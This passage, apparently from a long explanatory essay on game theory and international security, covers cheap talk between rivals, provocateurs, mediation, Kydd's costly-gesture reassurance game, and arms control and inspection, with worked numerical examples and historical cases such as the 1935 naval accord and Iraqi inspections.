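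In this example, only about one in 77 very tough players is hostile. The others would prefer peace to a surprise attack, but they say Dove and then attack because they won't accept an 8.6% risk. A victim who took the broken promise as proof of hostile goals would therefore nearly always be wrong, because the cause is nearly always fear.

The scheme also depends on a very small incentive. A fairly tough player expects to lose about 0.08 whatever it does, and saying Hawk beats its next-best choice by at most about 0.0001. If these players said Dove like everyone else, the word would carry no information and both sides would attack. There are other equilibria too. Both sides can always ignore what they hear, and the two equations have a second solution, in which almost half of all players say Hawk and peace survives only about half the time.

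Above all, hostile players must be rare. If m rises to 0.01, so that 1.1% of players are hostile, the chance of peace drops to 58%. The equations have no solution once m passes about 0.086, so the scheme is impossible at 0.1, the value in most of the earlier examples, where 11% of players are hostile. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if the other side is likely enough to be hostile, no message can persuade a benign player to trust it.

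They find all three strategies in history. Hitler played the insincere Dove in 1935, when he signed an accord he did not intend to respect, limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. The British could not easily judge his strength but thought the chance worth taking. Ronald Reagan played the Hawk by calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Such labels are easy to apply in hindsight, but the British could not have known in 1935 which kind of Dove Hitler was, and the model implies that nothing he said could have told them.

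A hostile message is easier to believe than a friendly one. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) describes how Russia asked Germany in 1876 what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply required no sacrifice and committed Germany to nothing, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that unfriendly words can lead the listener to arm, find new allies or strike first, so a state has reason to avoid them unless it means them, while friendly words don't carry these risks. In some equilibria of his model, a state that is ready to fight keeps quiet about it to catch the other side unprepared.

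### When both sides doubt the same facts

The players in Baliga and Sjöström's model are unsure of each other's preferences. In Acharya and Ramsay's *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), two countries are instead unsure how far current military technology favours the attacker. If it favours the attacker enough, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise a stag hunt. Each country has its own slightly inaccurate reading of the balance, as in the global games described earlier. In the main versions of the model, g + l is above 1, so attack is risk-dominant.

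Without talk, both countries attack whatever their readings, even when each is certain that the game is a stag hunt and that the other is certain too. There is still doubt about what each side believes about the other's beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay use this doubt to represent leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them.

Talk doesn't help these countries, and the simplest of the proofs shows why. Suppose some message could persuade a country to hold back. There would then be a lowest reading at which either country would ever do so. Let A be the country with that reading. If B's reading is slightly lower, B will attack, but it would still like A to hold back, so it sends the message that persuades A. A therefore can't tell from the message whether B will attack, and the chance that B's reading is lower is more than A can tolerate. So A attacks after all, which means no such lowest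 reading can exist.

They prove this for any set of messages only when the readings come in whole steps. With continuous readings, they prove two narrower results. If only one country can speak, talk fails with any finite list of possible messages. If both can speak and each has two messages, they prove that talk fails only when l is more than seven times 1 − g. With l at 0.5, g would have to be above 0.93, which makes a surprise attack almost as good as peace. They leave open whether a richer conversation could work.

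The two models differ in whether a player's private information concerns only that player. In both, every player wants the other to hold back. In the model where the information concerns only the player, someone with a cost of 0.08 wants something different from a conversation than someone with a cost of 0.5, even though both face the same range of opponents, so one of them will say Hawk. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, a country about to attack and a country about to hold back may have almost identical readings, and so almost identical payoffs. Both want the reassuring reply, and neither would give it up in return for certainty. Acharya and Ramsay offer a similar explanation, though they note that related information doesn't always make talk useless. In an example by Baliga and the economist Stephen Morris, the two sides' types are correlated and one side's words still help.

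Acharya and Ramsay cite the First World War as an example of the kind of doubt they study, and the Second as an example of doubt about preferences. Baliga and Sjöström recount that in July 1914 Russia assured Germany that its mobilisation was not directed against it. Germany attacked France anyway, because its war plan called for defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Germany could have believed what Russia said about its goals and still worried that waiting would give Russia time to mobilise.

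### How a provocateur restarts the spiral

People other than the two leaders can also send messages. In 2000 the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon made a symbolic visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which helped spark the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, uses the visit as an example of a message from an extremist. Its model adds a third player, an extremist in country A who wants A to attack and B to hold back, and everyone knows this. Unlike B, the extremist knows what attacking would cost A's leader, and can only make a public statement.

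In the earlier example, costs range from 0 to 1.8, m is 0.1 and d is 1. Without the extremist, each side attacks only if its cost is below 0.2, so the chance of peace is 79%.

The extremist gains from a provocation only if it changes what A does. If A's leader would attack anyway, or would hold back regardless, a provocation only puts B on its guard. So when B sees one, it can correctly infer that A's leader will respond by attacking. B therefore attacks unless its own cost is above 1, which means a 56% chance of attack. Correctly expecting this, A's leader attacks if its cost is at most 0.6.

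The absence of a provocation is also bad news, because B can infer that A's leader is not one of those with costs between about 0.22 and 0.6, all of whom would have held back without an extremist. The remaining leaders are more likely to attack, so B raises its estimate of the danger from 11% to 15% and becomes slightly more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. Both sides are worse off than if the extremist did not exist, whether or not he speaks, and the overall chance of peace falls from 79% to 58%.

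Neither A nor B can safely ignore the provocateur alone, because the other will react. They might agree to ignore him together, but Baliga and Sjöström see several obstacles. If B proposes calm after a provocation, A may suspect that B is hostile and wants to trick it. Aumann's objection also applies, since each side would want the other to calm down even if it planned to attack. And leaders may lose support at home for looking weak, as Jimmy Carter did in the 1980 election during the Iranian hostage crisis. If the political reward for a tough response is large enough, mutual restraint after a provocation is no longer an equilibrium, even for two leaders who trust each other's sincerity.

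In the model, the extremist knows a great deal, including how his own leader would react. One who didn't know this could easily misjudge, and leave his country holding back while the other attacked. Baliga and Sjöström find that such an extremist has more to gain from provocation when tension is already high. A second extremist in country B doesn't necessarily make things worse, because his silence or speech reveals something about B's leader too.

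Leaders may also have reasons to welcome a provocation. In a model by Malis (2025), a leader who wants to fight needs to convince a domestic audience or an ally that the other side is hostile. Cheap talk can provoke the other side into moving first, which wins the leader that support but gives his opponent the military advantage of an early start.

A peace campaigner can't use the same method to calm the two sides. Baliga and Sjöström show that in this game a third party who wants both sides to hold back would send the calming message whatever he knew about A's leader. Both sides would realise this, so they would learn nothing from the message.

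### What a mediator can add

Mediators have a similar problem. *Which side are you on?* (Harvard Gazette, 2002) quotes a working paper in which the political scientist Andrew Kydd considers a mediator who advises one side to moderate its demands because the other is determined to fight. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a strong incentive to say this even when it is false. Kydd (2006) finds that in a single round of talks, a mediator can be believed only if they care about the issue in dispute, have moderate views on it and wouldn't lose too much from conflict. A mediator who wants only cooperation isn't believed, and neither is one who favours one side. But a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be believed despite having either fault to a limited degree.

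How the mediator gets its information also matters. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) describe two countries bargaining over territory. One has a cost of war of either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only it knows which. The other can make a modest demand, which its opponent will certainly accept, or a larger one, which only a high-cost opponent will accept. The larger demand has a better average outcome for the country making it, so it chooses that one, and half the time the result is war.

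Fey and Ramsay prove that when countries' private information is about their costs of war or their resolve, a mediator who knows only what they tell her can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly. A country with a high cost of war wants to appear to have a low one, so it has as much reason to lie to a mediator who will pass the information on as to its opponent. It can safely tell the truth if the mediator won't pass it on or wouldn't be believed, but then telling her changes nothing.

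A mediator needs her own source of information. In 1990, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates brought both governments evidence from US intelligence and war games about what a war would do to them, and told them that neither would gain. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only carried information, without an outside source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

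The answer changes if each side's secret is its strength, which affects what both would get from a war. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator can then do better than a simple exchange of messages by keeping what each side tells her confidential, even if she has no information of her own and no enforcement power. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1, and war would destroy 30% of it. A strong side would win the remaining 0.7 against a weak one, while two equally strong sides would get 0.35 each. A strong side that knew its opponent was weak would therefore fight rather than accept an equal split. If it isn't sure, it will accept an equal split if the chance that the opponent is weak is at most 43%.

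A mediator who has met each side privately can sometimes propose an equal split without revealing that one of them is weak. This makes it safer for a weak side to tell her the truth. She must also be willing to walk away sometimes when both sides claim to be strong, even though war will follow, because otherwise every weak side would claim to be strong. A mediator who would never walk away might do no better than direct talks.

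Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested this in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020) with a computer that followed the best possible mediation plan, which they explained to the participants. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to their opponents, as the theory predicts, but peace was no more frequent. The plan works only if strong players can rely on the reports behind a proposal, and even a little lying gives them reason to reject the proposal. The liars had little reason to stop, because two thirds of the weaker participants lost no more than 5% of their payoff by departing from their best strategy.

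These bargaining games are only a rough guide to pre-emption, because in them neither side gains by striking before the other is ready. Baliga and Sjöström left open whether a mediator could keep the peace in their own game when hostile players are too common for direct talk to work. In that game the players' costs are private, and Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator without outside information adds nothing when the private information is about costs.

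## When does a costly gesture prove benign intent?

Where hostile players are common, words can't reassure anybody. A side can instead do something that a hostile player would be reluctant to do. The economist Michael Spence made this idea famous in 1973 with an example from the job market. He argued that a degree can be evidence of an applicant's ability even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able students find it harder to get one. Similarly, a government might show that it is benign by giving up something that a hostile government would insist on keeping.

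### Kydd's reassurance game

The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd developed the argument in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

His players play two rounds. In the running example, the second round has the usual payoffs, and the first has those payoffs multiplied by α. If α is 0.5, a peaceful first round is worth 0.5 to a benign player and a peaceful second round is worth 1. The players move simultaneously in each round, but each sees the other's first move before making its second.

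An attack in the first round can be something short of war. For example, if the two sides have agreed to withdraw some troops from a border, one side "attacks" by keeping its own troops in place and taking advantage of the gap the other side leaves. The gesture is to refrain from attacking in this round, knowing that the other side might attack.

Suppose each side's trust in the other, t, is below one half. If they met only once, even benign players would attack. With two rounds, there can be a separating equilibrium, in which benign players hold back in the first round and hostile ones attack, revealing which type each player is. If both held back, they stay at peace in the second round. Otherwise, both attack.

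For this to be an equilibrium, hostile players must not want to copy the gesture. A hostile player that holds back in the first round gives up 0.5α whatever the other side does. Against a benign opponent it gets 0.5α instead of α, and against a hostile one it gets −0.5α instead of 0. In return, it has a chance, t, that its opponent is benign, takes it for a friend and leaves itself open in the second round. A surprise attack is then worth 1, while a hostile player that had shown its hand would get 0. So it refuses to copy the gesture if 0.5α is at least t, or

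α ≥ 2t.

Benign players must also be willing to take the risk. If the opponent is hostile, the gesture costs a benign player 0.5α. If the opponent is benign, the gesture gains it 0.5α in the first round, because it prefers peace to a one-sided attack, and another 1 in the second, because peace replaces mutual attack. It therefore holds back if t(1 + 0.5α) is at least (1 − t) × 0.5α, or

α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

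| Trust (t) | Smallest α at which hostile players won't copy the gesture | Largest α at which benign players will risk it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

When t is 0.2 and α is 0.5, a benign player expects 0.1 from making the gesture and 0.05 from attacking, while a hostile player expects 0.05 from the gesture and 0.1 from attacking. If α fell to 0.3, hostile players would make the gesture too, and if it rose to 1, benign players wouldn't make it.

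The upper limit is always above the lower one, because 1 − 2t is less than 1. So however low trust falls, there is some gesture that benign players will make and hostile players won't. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) quote Kydd's conclusion that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". They trace it to the fact that both types lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but only hostile players pass up a gain when they hold back against a benign opponent.

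This result may be of little practical use. A benign player is more willing than a hostile one to make the gesture only because of what happens when the opponent is benign, and at a trust of 0.01 the opponent is benign one time in a hundred. The largest workable gesture is then just 2% bigger than the smallest, and no government can judge the value of a troop withdrawal that precisely. Both sides would also need to agree on how much they mistrust each other. The ranges of workable gestures at trust levels of 0.1 and 0.2 don't overlap, so a gesture that works at one level would be worthless or too frightening at the other. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that the range shrinks as trust falls, and in their laboratory test of the game, benign pairs made peace less often when they started with less trust.

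### What the gesture buys, and when it misleads

A benign player loses by making the gesture only if the opponent is hostile, since two benign players would rather hold back anyway. At a trust of 0.2, four out of five benign players who make it will meet a hostile opponent and lose 0.5α. They accept that risk for a one-in-five chance of a peace that would otherwise have been impossible.

That peace is also secure. After both sides have held back, each knows that the other is benign and that its own gesture has proved its benign intent to the other. This solves the problem of one-sided trust, which a private assurance to one side can't do.

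The game assumes that a loss in the first round does not affect the second. If the gesture meant withdrawing troops that A needed to survive a surprise attack, A would lose more than 0.5α by making it and would be right to refuse.

More trust can make gestures less informative. The smallest convincing gesture, 2t, rises with trust because a hostile player gains more from posing as benign when it is more likely to meet somebody worth deceiving. If t is 0.6, a gesture must be worth at least 1.2 times the second round to keep hostile players from copying it. If α is only 0.5, everybody holds back in the first round, so nobody learns anything. Benign players' trust is still above one half, so they hold back again in the second round, and 40% of their opponents attack them.

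Yoder and Haynes describe an equilibrium, when trust is below one half and the gesture requires too little sacrifice, in which hostile players sometimes copy the gesture and benign players sometimes believe it. The gesture can reassure a benign player only if seeing it makes that player think its opponent is at least as likely to be benign as hostile. If trust starts at 0.2, this means that no more than a quarter of hostile players can copy the gesture.

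*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) describes a related pattern in a security dilemma played by overlapping generations. When reassurance has an intermediate cost, ordinary players sometimes send it, but only after privately seeing something alarming. Bad types copy them just often enough to keep the listeners undecided. If these exchanges have even a small chance of leaking, they create a public reputation that can lead to lasting peace or lasting conflict between the two sides.

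Mutual attack in both rounds is also always an equilibrium, as it is in the single game. Kydd sets it aside because he thinks it unrealistic that players who trust each other enough would settle on it. Yoder and Haynes add that two benign players can infer from the first-round gesture which outcome to expect in the second. This is reasonable once both have made the gesture, but neither player will make it if they expect every player, benign or not, to attack.

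### Burning money and tying hands

Gestures can be costly in different ways, and the difference affects how well they reassure. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how states judge each other's intentions, counts an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state can't recover or severely limits what the state can do later. The political scientist James Fearon gave these two methods their usual names, "sinking costs" and "tying hands", in 1997.

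Fearon was mainly interested in how a state shows that it is willing to fight. Sunk costs suit that purpose, because a state that cares more about an issue will spend more on it. They are much less useful for showing that a state is peaceful. Suppose each side in the running game could publicly burn some money beforehand. A benign opponent's trust is worth 1 to a benign player, who gets peace instead of mutual attack, and also 1 to a hostile player, who gets to make a surprise attack instead. Both would burn up to the same amount, so burning money would not show which type a player is. It could reassure only if benign players valued peace more than hostile players valued a surprise attack.

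Tying hands works better because the penalty falls only on a side that breaks its word. Each side could, for example, post a bond worth 0.6 that it loses if it makes an unprovoked attack. A benign player at peace would keep its bond. For a hostile player, a lone attack would be worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 it gets from peace. A hostile player might therefore post the bond too, but it would then have no reason to attack, so its opponent wouldn't need to know which type it was.

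Joining an international organisation constrains a state only if the other members can punish it, and great powers are hard to punish. Voters, party rivals or generals may be better able to punish a great power's leader. Yoder and Haynes mention leaders who publicly commit themselves to a peaceful ideology before domestic audiences that would punish them for departing from it. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how officials judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that a gesture's cost can't explain why officials believe some gestures and not others. It argues that officials look for evidence that the leader making the gesture has risked his own political position by giving up some control over domestic politics.

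### Giving up the means of attack

A state can also restrain itself without outside help by giving up the weapons it would need for an attack. Jervis argued that this is possible when offensive and defensive weapons differ. A benign state can then protect itself with fortifications and other forces that are of little use abroad, while a hostile state that did the same would lose the means to get what it wants. As with the bond, this reassures neighbours even if they distrust the state's goals, provided that it can't rebuild the weapons quickly.

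It isn't always obvious which weapons those are. In Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser uses the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned missile defences. Though defensive, these systems would have threatened each side's deterrent, because a country that could shoot down its rival's surviving missiles could strike first and escape retaliation. Each side gave the other less reason to attack in a crisis by leaving itself open to retaliation.

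Glaser has argued since the 1990s that restraint of this kind can be a form of self-help. A purely selfish state may be safer with fewer weapons if arming would frighten a rival into arming or attacking, although realists usually assume that a state with no higher authority to protect it should arm as heavily as it can. The state doesn't need to trust its rival much to benefit from restraint, because hostility it provokes is dangerous whether or not the rival was hostile to begin with.

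### Small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". One side announces a series of small concessions, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond in kind. It carries out each step on schedule, even without a response, and in a way the other side can check. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side resists, but only enough to restore the previous position. The first side keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate throughout, so that no single concession exposes it to disaster.

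Kydd's game suggests both why this might work and why it might not. When trust is very low, a benign player will risk only a small gesture, so a side that insists on starting with a large one will never start. But a hostile player loses little by copying a small gesture. Osgood's answer would be to keep making them. A hostile player that copies ten gestures and loses 0.02 on each loses 0.2 in total, the same as for a single gesture with α at 0.4. That is just enough to deter it when trust is 0.2.

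A benign player also gains from splitting the gesture into small steps, because it can stop after the first betrayal with most of its position intact. Knowing this, a hostile opponent that would have betrayed a single large gesture may cooperate with several small ones and wait for a step worth exploiting. Gradual steps therefore protect a benign side less well against a patient enemy than against an impatient one.

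### Choices at home

When trust is low in Kydd's game, the obstacle to making a costly gesture is fear of exploitation. Governments can sometimes avoid this obstacle by making the gesture at home. If a government releases political prisoners or loosens its control over the press, its rival can usually do little to exploit the change. A government that wants such reforms for their own sake loses nothing by making them, however little it trusts anyone abroad.

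Such a reform is informative only if hostile governments are less likely to make it. The link between domestic and foreign policy is loose, so some hostile governments may make it too. If trust starts at 0.2, and all benign governments and a third of hostile ones would adopt a reform, seeing it raises the other side's trust to about 0.43. That is below the 0.5 that a benign player needs in the running game, so the reform alone can't prevent an attack.

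It could make a later gesture much easier, though. If both sides carried out such a reform, any gesture worth between 0.86 and 6 times the second round would separate benign players from hostile ones, compared with between 0.4 and 0.67 times at the original trust of 0.2. The two sides could then judge the gesture's size less precisely and make a much bolder one.

The reform doesn't have to be liberal to reassure another government. When Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a military coup in 1961, American officials worried about his past Communist ties, and a crackdown on Communists at home helped to reassure them. But they were unsure which side he was on and did not fear that he would attack the United States. A rival that fears a surprise attack will want a gesture more closely related to military forces.

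### Too cheap or too dangerous

Offensive realists doubt that benign states can find suitable gestures often enough to matter. They hold that great powers have to compete for power because no higher authority protects them. The political scientist John Mearsheimer writes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" in a 2026 article, which *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* in India's World summarises. Yoder and Haynes call the offensive realists' objection to reassurance a "Goldilocks problem". A frightened state finds any convincing gesture too dangerous to make. If a gesture is safe, hostile states will make it too, and hide their aims until a better opportunity comes.

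Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, links what a costly gesture can prove to military technology. If defence has the advantage, all states have reason to choose defensive weapons, so a state would have to make very large concessions to show that it was benign. If attack has the advantage, restraint leaves a state vulnerable. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage. His examples are the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies.

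Kydd's game produces a similar pattern when the second-strike loss, l, changes. For any l, the gesture must be worth at least t / (l(1 − t) + 0.5t) to deter hostile players and at most t / (l(1 − t) − 0.5t) for benign players to risk it. If the second denominator is zero or negative, there is no upper limit. The table keeps trust at 0.2.

| Second-strike loss (l) | Gestures that separate benign from hostile players |
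|---|---|
| 0.05 | α of at least 1.43 |
| 0.5 | α from 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 5 | α from 0.049 to 0.051 |

In the top row, where a surprise attack does its victim little harm, a player must give up more than the second round is worth before a gesture proves benign intent. But a benign player in that position hardly needs proof, because its mistrust cutoff is 0.91. It would hold back from attacking even if it thought there was an 80% chance that the other side was hostile. Gestures are too small to convince mainly when both sides could keep the peace without them.

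Montgomery's argument is much stronger in the bottom row. There, a surprise attack would be catastrophic, both sides badly need reassurance, and the range of gestures that would work is so narrow that they could find one only by luck. Kydd is still right that such gestures exist. Governments in this position would do better with gestures that the other side can't exploit, such as domestic reforms, or with changes that make a first strike less damaging.

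### How sure does a state need to be?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues more broadly that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. He summarised the argument in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Great powers rarely make deep cuts in their arms, he argues, because the cuts would leave them vulnerable and look like weakness. They can't signal with defensive weapons either, since their many missions require a mixture of forces. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments failed to agree on which weapons were offensive and which were defensive. Bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations, he adds, have neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for breaking the rules.

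He is persuasive about institutions without penalties, since joining one is close to cheap talk. The rarity of arms cuts is weaker evidence, because Kydd's game also predicts few large gestures when trust is low. Benign players are afraid to make them, and hostile ones don't want to. The missile treaty suggests that two governments can sometimes agree on which weapons would help an attacker, even though sixty governments in 1932 could not agree on a general rule.

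Rosato also doubts that domestic politics reveals much about a state's intentions. He points out that leaders of democracies can keep their plans secret and shape what the public knows, and that states with a shared ideology have often fought each other. In the First World War, for example, Germany fought Britain, France, Italy and the United States, and he counts all five as liberal great powers. Many historians would object to calling the Kaiser's Germany liberal, but the example is still a fair reason not to infer a state's foreign policy directly from its constitution.

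Like Jervis, Rosato points out that even a state that wants only security may attack to get it. But when both players in Kydd's game make the gesture, they remove their fear of each other as well as their doubt about each other's goals, so a benign player no longer has a reason to pre-empt. It might still have a preventive motive, and Rosato thinks future intentions are even harder to know than present ones.

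*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) responded to Rosato's article, and the dispute has continued. Yoder and Haynes think offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states, because a rational observer can't keep assuming the worst after seeing a gesture that benign states are even slightly more likely to make than hostile ones. It has to raise its trust. They allow that the theory may still describe the behavior of many leaders.

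Much of the disagreement is about how much trust is enough. Rosato asks whether great powers can be *confident* that others are peaceful. In the running game, a benign player needs only a better than even chance that the other side is benign, but this threshold rises with l. If l were 49.5, a benign player would hold back only if it was at least 99% sure that the other side was benign, so a gesture that left any real doubt would be useless. A country that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike is in roughly this position.

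Rosato's cases suggest that states can doubt each other's intentions and still remain at peace. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, he argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident of each other's good intentions. He applies this even to supposed examples of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, which did not fight each other. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) finds that the security dilemma almost always makes great powers compete for the means to security. Two states can compete like this for decades without either deciding to strike first.

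## Can inspection and limits on weapons do what promises cannot?

A limit on weapons can work whatever a side's intentions are, unlike a gesture that involves a sacrifice, which reassures by showing those intentions. Schelling's example of a player who loses the ability to surprise the other showed that the side accepting such a limit may also benefit. That side doesn't have to give up surprise altogether.

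Let h be the value of winning a war, which may be greater than 1, the value of peace. If surprise attacks always succeeded, a player with h at 1.5 would attack even a peaceful opponent. Suppose instead that surprise succeeds only with probability Q, and that when it fails both sides fight on equal terms and get 0. A lone attack is then worth Qh on average to the attacker and −Qh to its victim. If each side also has a probability P of attacking unprovoked, Schelling shows that peace holds as long as

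P < 1 − Qh.

With h at 1.5 and P at 0.2, Q must be below about 0.53.

If Q is 0.6 for both sides, they attack each other and get nothing. A can prevent this alone by visibly reducing its own Q to 0.2. Even with B's Q still at 0.6, restraint then becomes the better choice for both, and is worth about 0.54 to A and 0.74 to B. B gets more although it gave up nothing, but A is still far better off than before. If A reduced its Q only to 0.3, B would still be too frightened to wait.

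A partner who buys the other a padlock for their shared vault makes the same bargain, giving up a chance to steal in exchange for someone to do business with.

Some changes would help both sides but are hard to verify. For example, each side might agree to wait for clearer evidence of an attack before responding, so that fewer false alarms lead to war. Schelling pointed out that neither could check whether the other had kept this agreement. An inspector can examine a radar station but can't observe how long its operators would wait to be sure, because they haven't decided yet. Schelling concluded that the two sides might have to change their equipment instead, by building forces that are poorly suited to surprise attack or by paying for better warning systems.

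### Fewer weapons can be more dangerous

Schelling's measures against surprise attack aimed to protect weapons more than people, so that each side's missiles would survive a first strike. This led him to the uncomfortable conclusion that deep cuts in missiles could make war more likely, because a small force is easier to destroy in a first strike.

Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to threaten a terrible enough revenge, and each missile fired at it has an even chance of destroying one of its own. The attacker fires all its missiles at once and can't see which have hit. The table, based on Schelling's figures, shows roughly how many missiles the attacker needs to reduce the other side to 100.

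| Missiles allowed to each side | Missiles an attacker needs | Missiles it would have to hide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

Under the lowest limit, a country could come close to disarming its rival without cheating, but under the highest it would have to build and conceal twice as many missiles as the treaty allowed. A higher limit therefore also makes inspection easier, because small violations don't matter.

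Schelling called this picture too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. It also depends on each missile having only one warhead, and from the 1970s both superpowers built missiles that carried several. With three warheads on each, a country with 800 missiles would have the 2,400 shots it needed, and the limit of 800 would be no safer than the limit of 200 in the table.

For the same reason, he welcomed missile submarines on both sides, since a side has no need to fire first if its enemy cannot find its submarines. He thought the US Navy should try hard to find a way to detect them, in case the Soviet Union found a way, but he hoped that none existed.

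In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that bargains over inspection and weapons limits don't depend on trust. Rulers who hated each other, for example, used to exchange hostages and drink from the same glass. He thought pretending to trust each other might even stop two governments from seeing what they had in common. But he admitted that it takes careful analysis to tell a stabilising weapon from a dangerous one, and that the answer may soon change. A satellite that gives warning of an attack one year may help an attacker find targets the next.

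### Evidence that a liar can't produce

Inspection provides what game theorists call hard evidence. A hostile government can claim to be peaceful as easily as a benign one, but if its missile shed is full, it can hide that from inspectors only by keeping them out.

A government that refuses inspection also reveals something about its forces. Suppose a government may have zero, one, two or three divisions hidden near a border, and its neighbour thinks each number equally likely. A government with none will invite inspectors. The neighbour then expects a government that refuses to have two divisions on average instead of one and a half, so a government with one division does better to invite them as well. The same reasoning then applies to a government with two, so only a government with three refuses. Economists call this unravelling. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) traces the result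 to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, and notes that it applies when everybody knows what the party with the evidence wants.

Inspectors cannot observe whether a side prefers peace, but inspection can make a hostile side behave peacefully. In the running game, a lone attack is worth 1 to a hostile B and peace is worth 0.5. Suppose B must prepare before it attacks, and A's inspectors detect the preparations with probability p. If they detect them, A attacks too and both sides get 0. Preparing an attack is then worth 1 − p to B, so B prefers peace when p exceeds one half. A would then be safe even if its mistrust of B were 0.99.

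This works only if A acts on what its inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors detected 80% of preparations and A responded to half of what they found, B would face only a 40% chance of failure and would go ahead. The institute also doubts that hostile opponents will agree to limit weapons they consider critical to their goals.

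Most inspection schemes try to catch the guilty, but Schelling thought governments should also prepare for moments when an innocent side urgently needs to prove its innocence. He quoted a scenario from the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, in which meteors appear on Soviet radar, Soviet bombers take off, and American bombers take off in response. Each fleet then sees the other over the Arctic and concludes that an attack has begun. Each government would want the other to know that it had not meant to attack, but its word would not be enough, because the other side would need to see its bombers turn back.

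In a crisis, the two governments would have a few hours at most to arrange inspections. Schelling therefore suggested that if they ever sent inspectors to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, they should give the inspectors more transport and communications equipment than that job required. The inspectors would then already be in place when a crisis came, and both sides would have a reason to help them.

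### When proof exposes a weakness

Governments limit their weapons far less often than the usefulness of hard evidence would suggest. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a government could open its territory to so much inspection that it couldn't hide cheating. They prove that if inspection revealed only whether a side was arming, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Both sides would save the cost of the weapons, and neither would be worse placed to fight.

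In practice, an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles also learns its layout. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so thorough that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Both limits appear in the running game. A hostile B keeps the peace only if p is at least 0.5. A is benign, so it values peace at 1 and a surprise attack at 0.5. Suppose that what A's inspectors learn about B's defences raises the value of that attack by s × p. If s is 0.8, A still prefers peace as long as p is at most 0.625, so both sides can keep the peace when p is between 0.5 and 0.625. If s is 1.25, A prefers peace only while p is at most 0.4, which is too low to restrain B. More thorough inspection would then make A prefer a surprise attack to peace,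 turning a benign player into a hostile one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model only one side can arm, but in their online appendix they extend the main results to the case where both can. They support the argument with three groups of cases.

The first is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman therefore reject the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Many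 American officials followed the logic of the unravelling argument and took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The second is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in full view, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use, so limits on them would have required inspectors. Allied inspectors in Germany had already shown that such inspection was possible. But the British government feared that inspectors would discover how low its own stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". His colleagues worried that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

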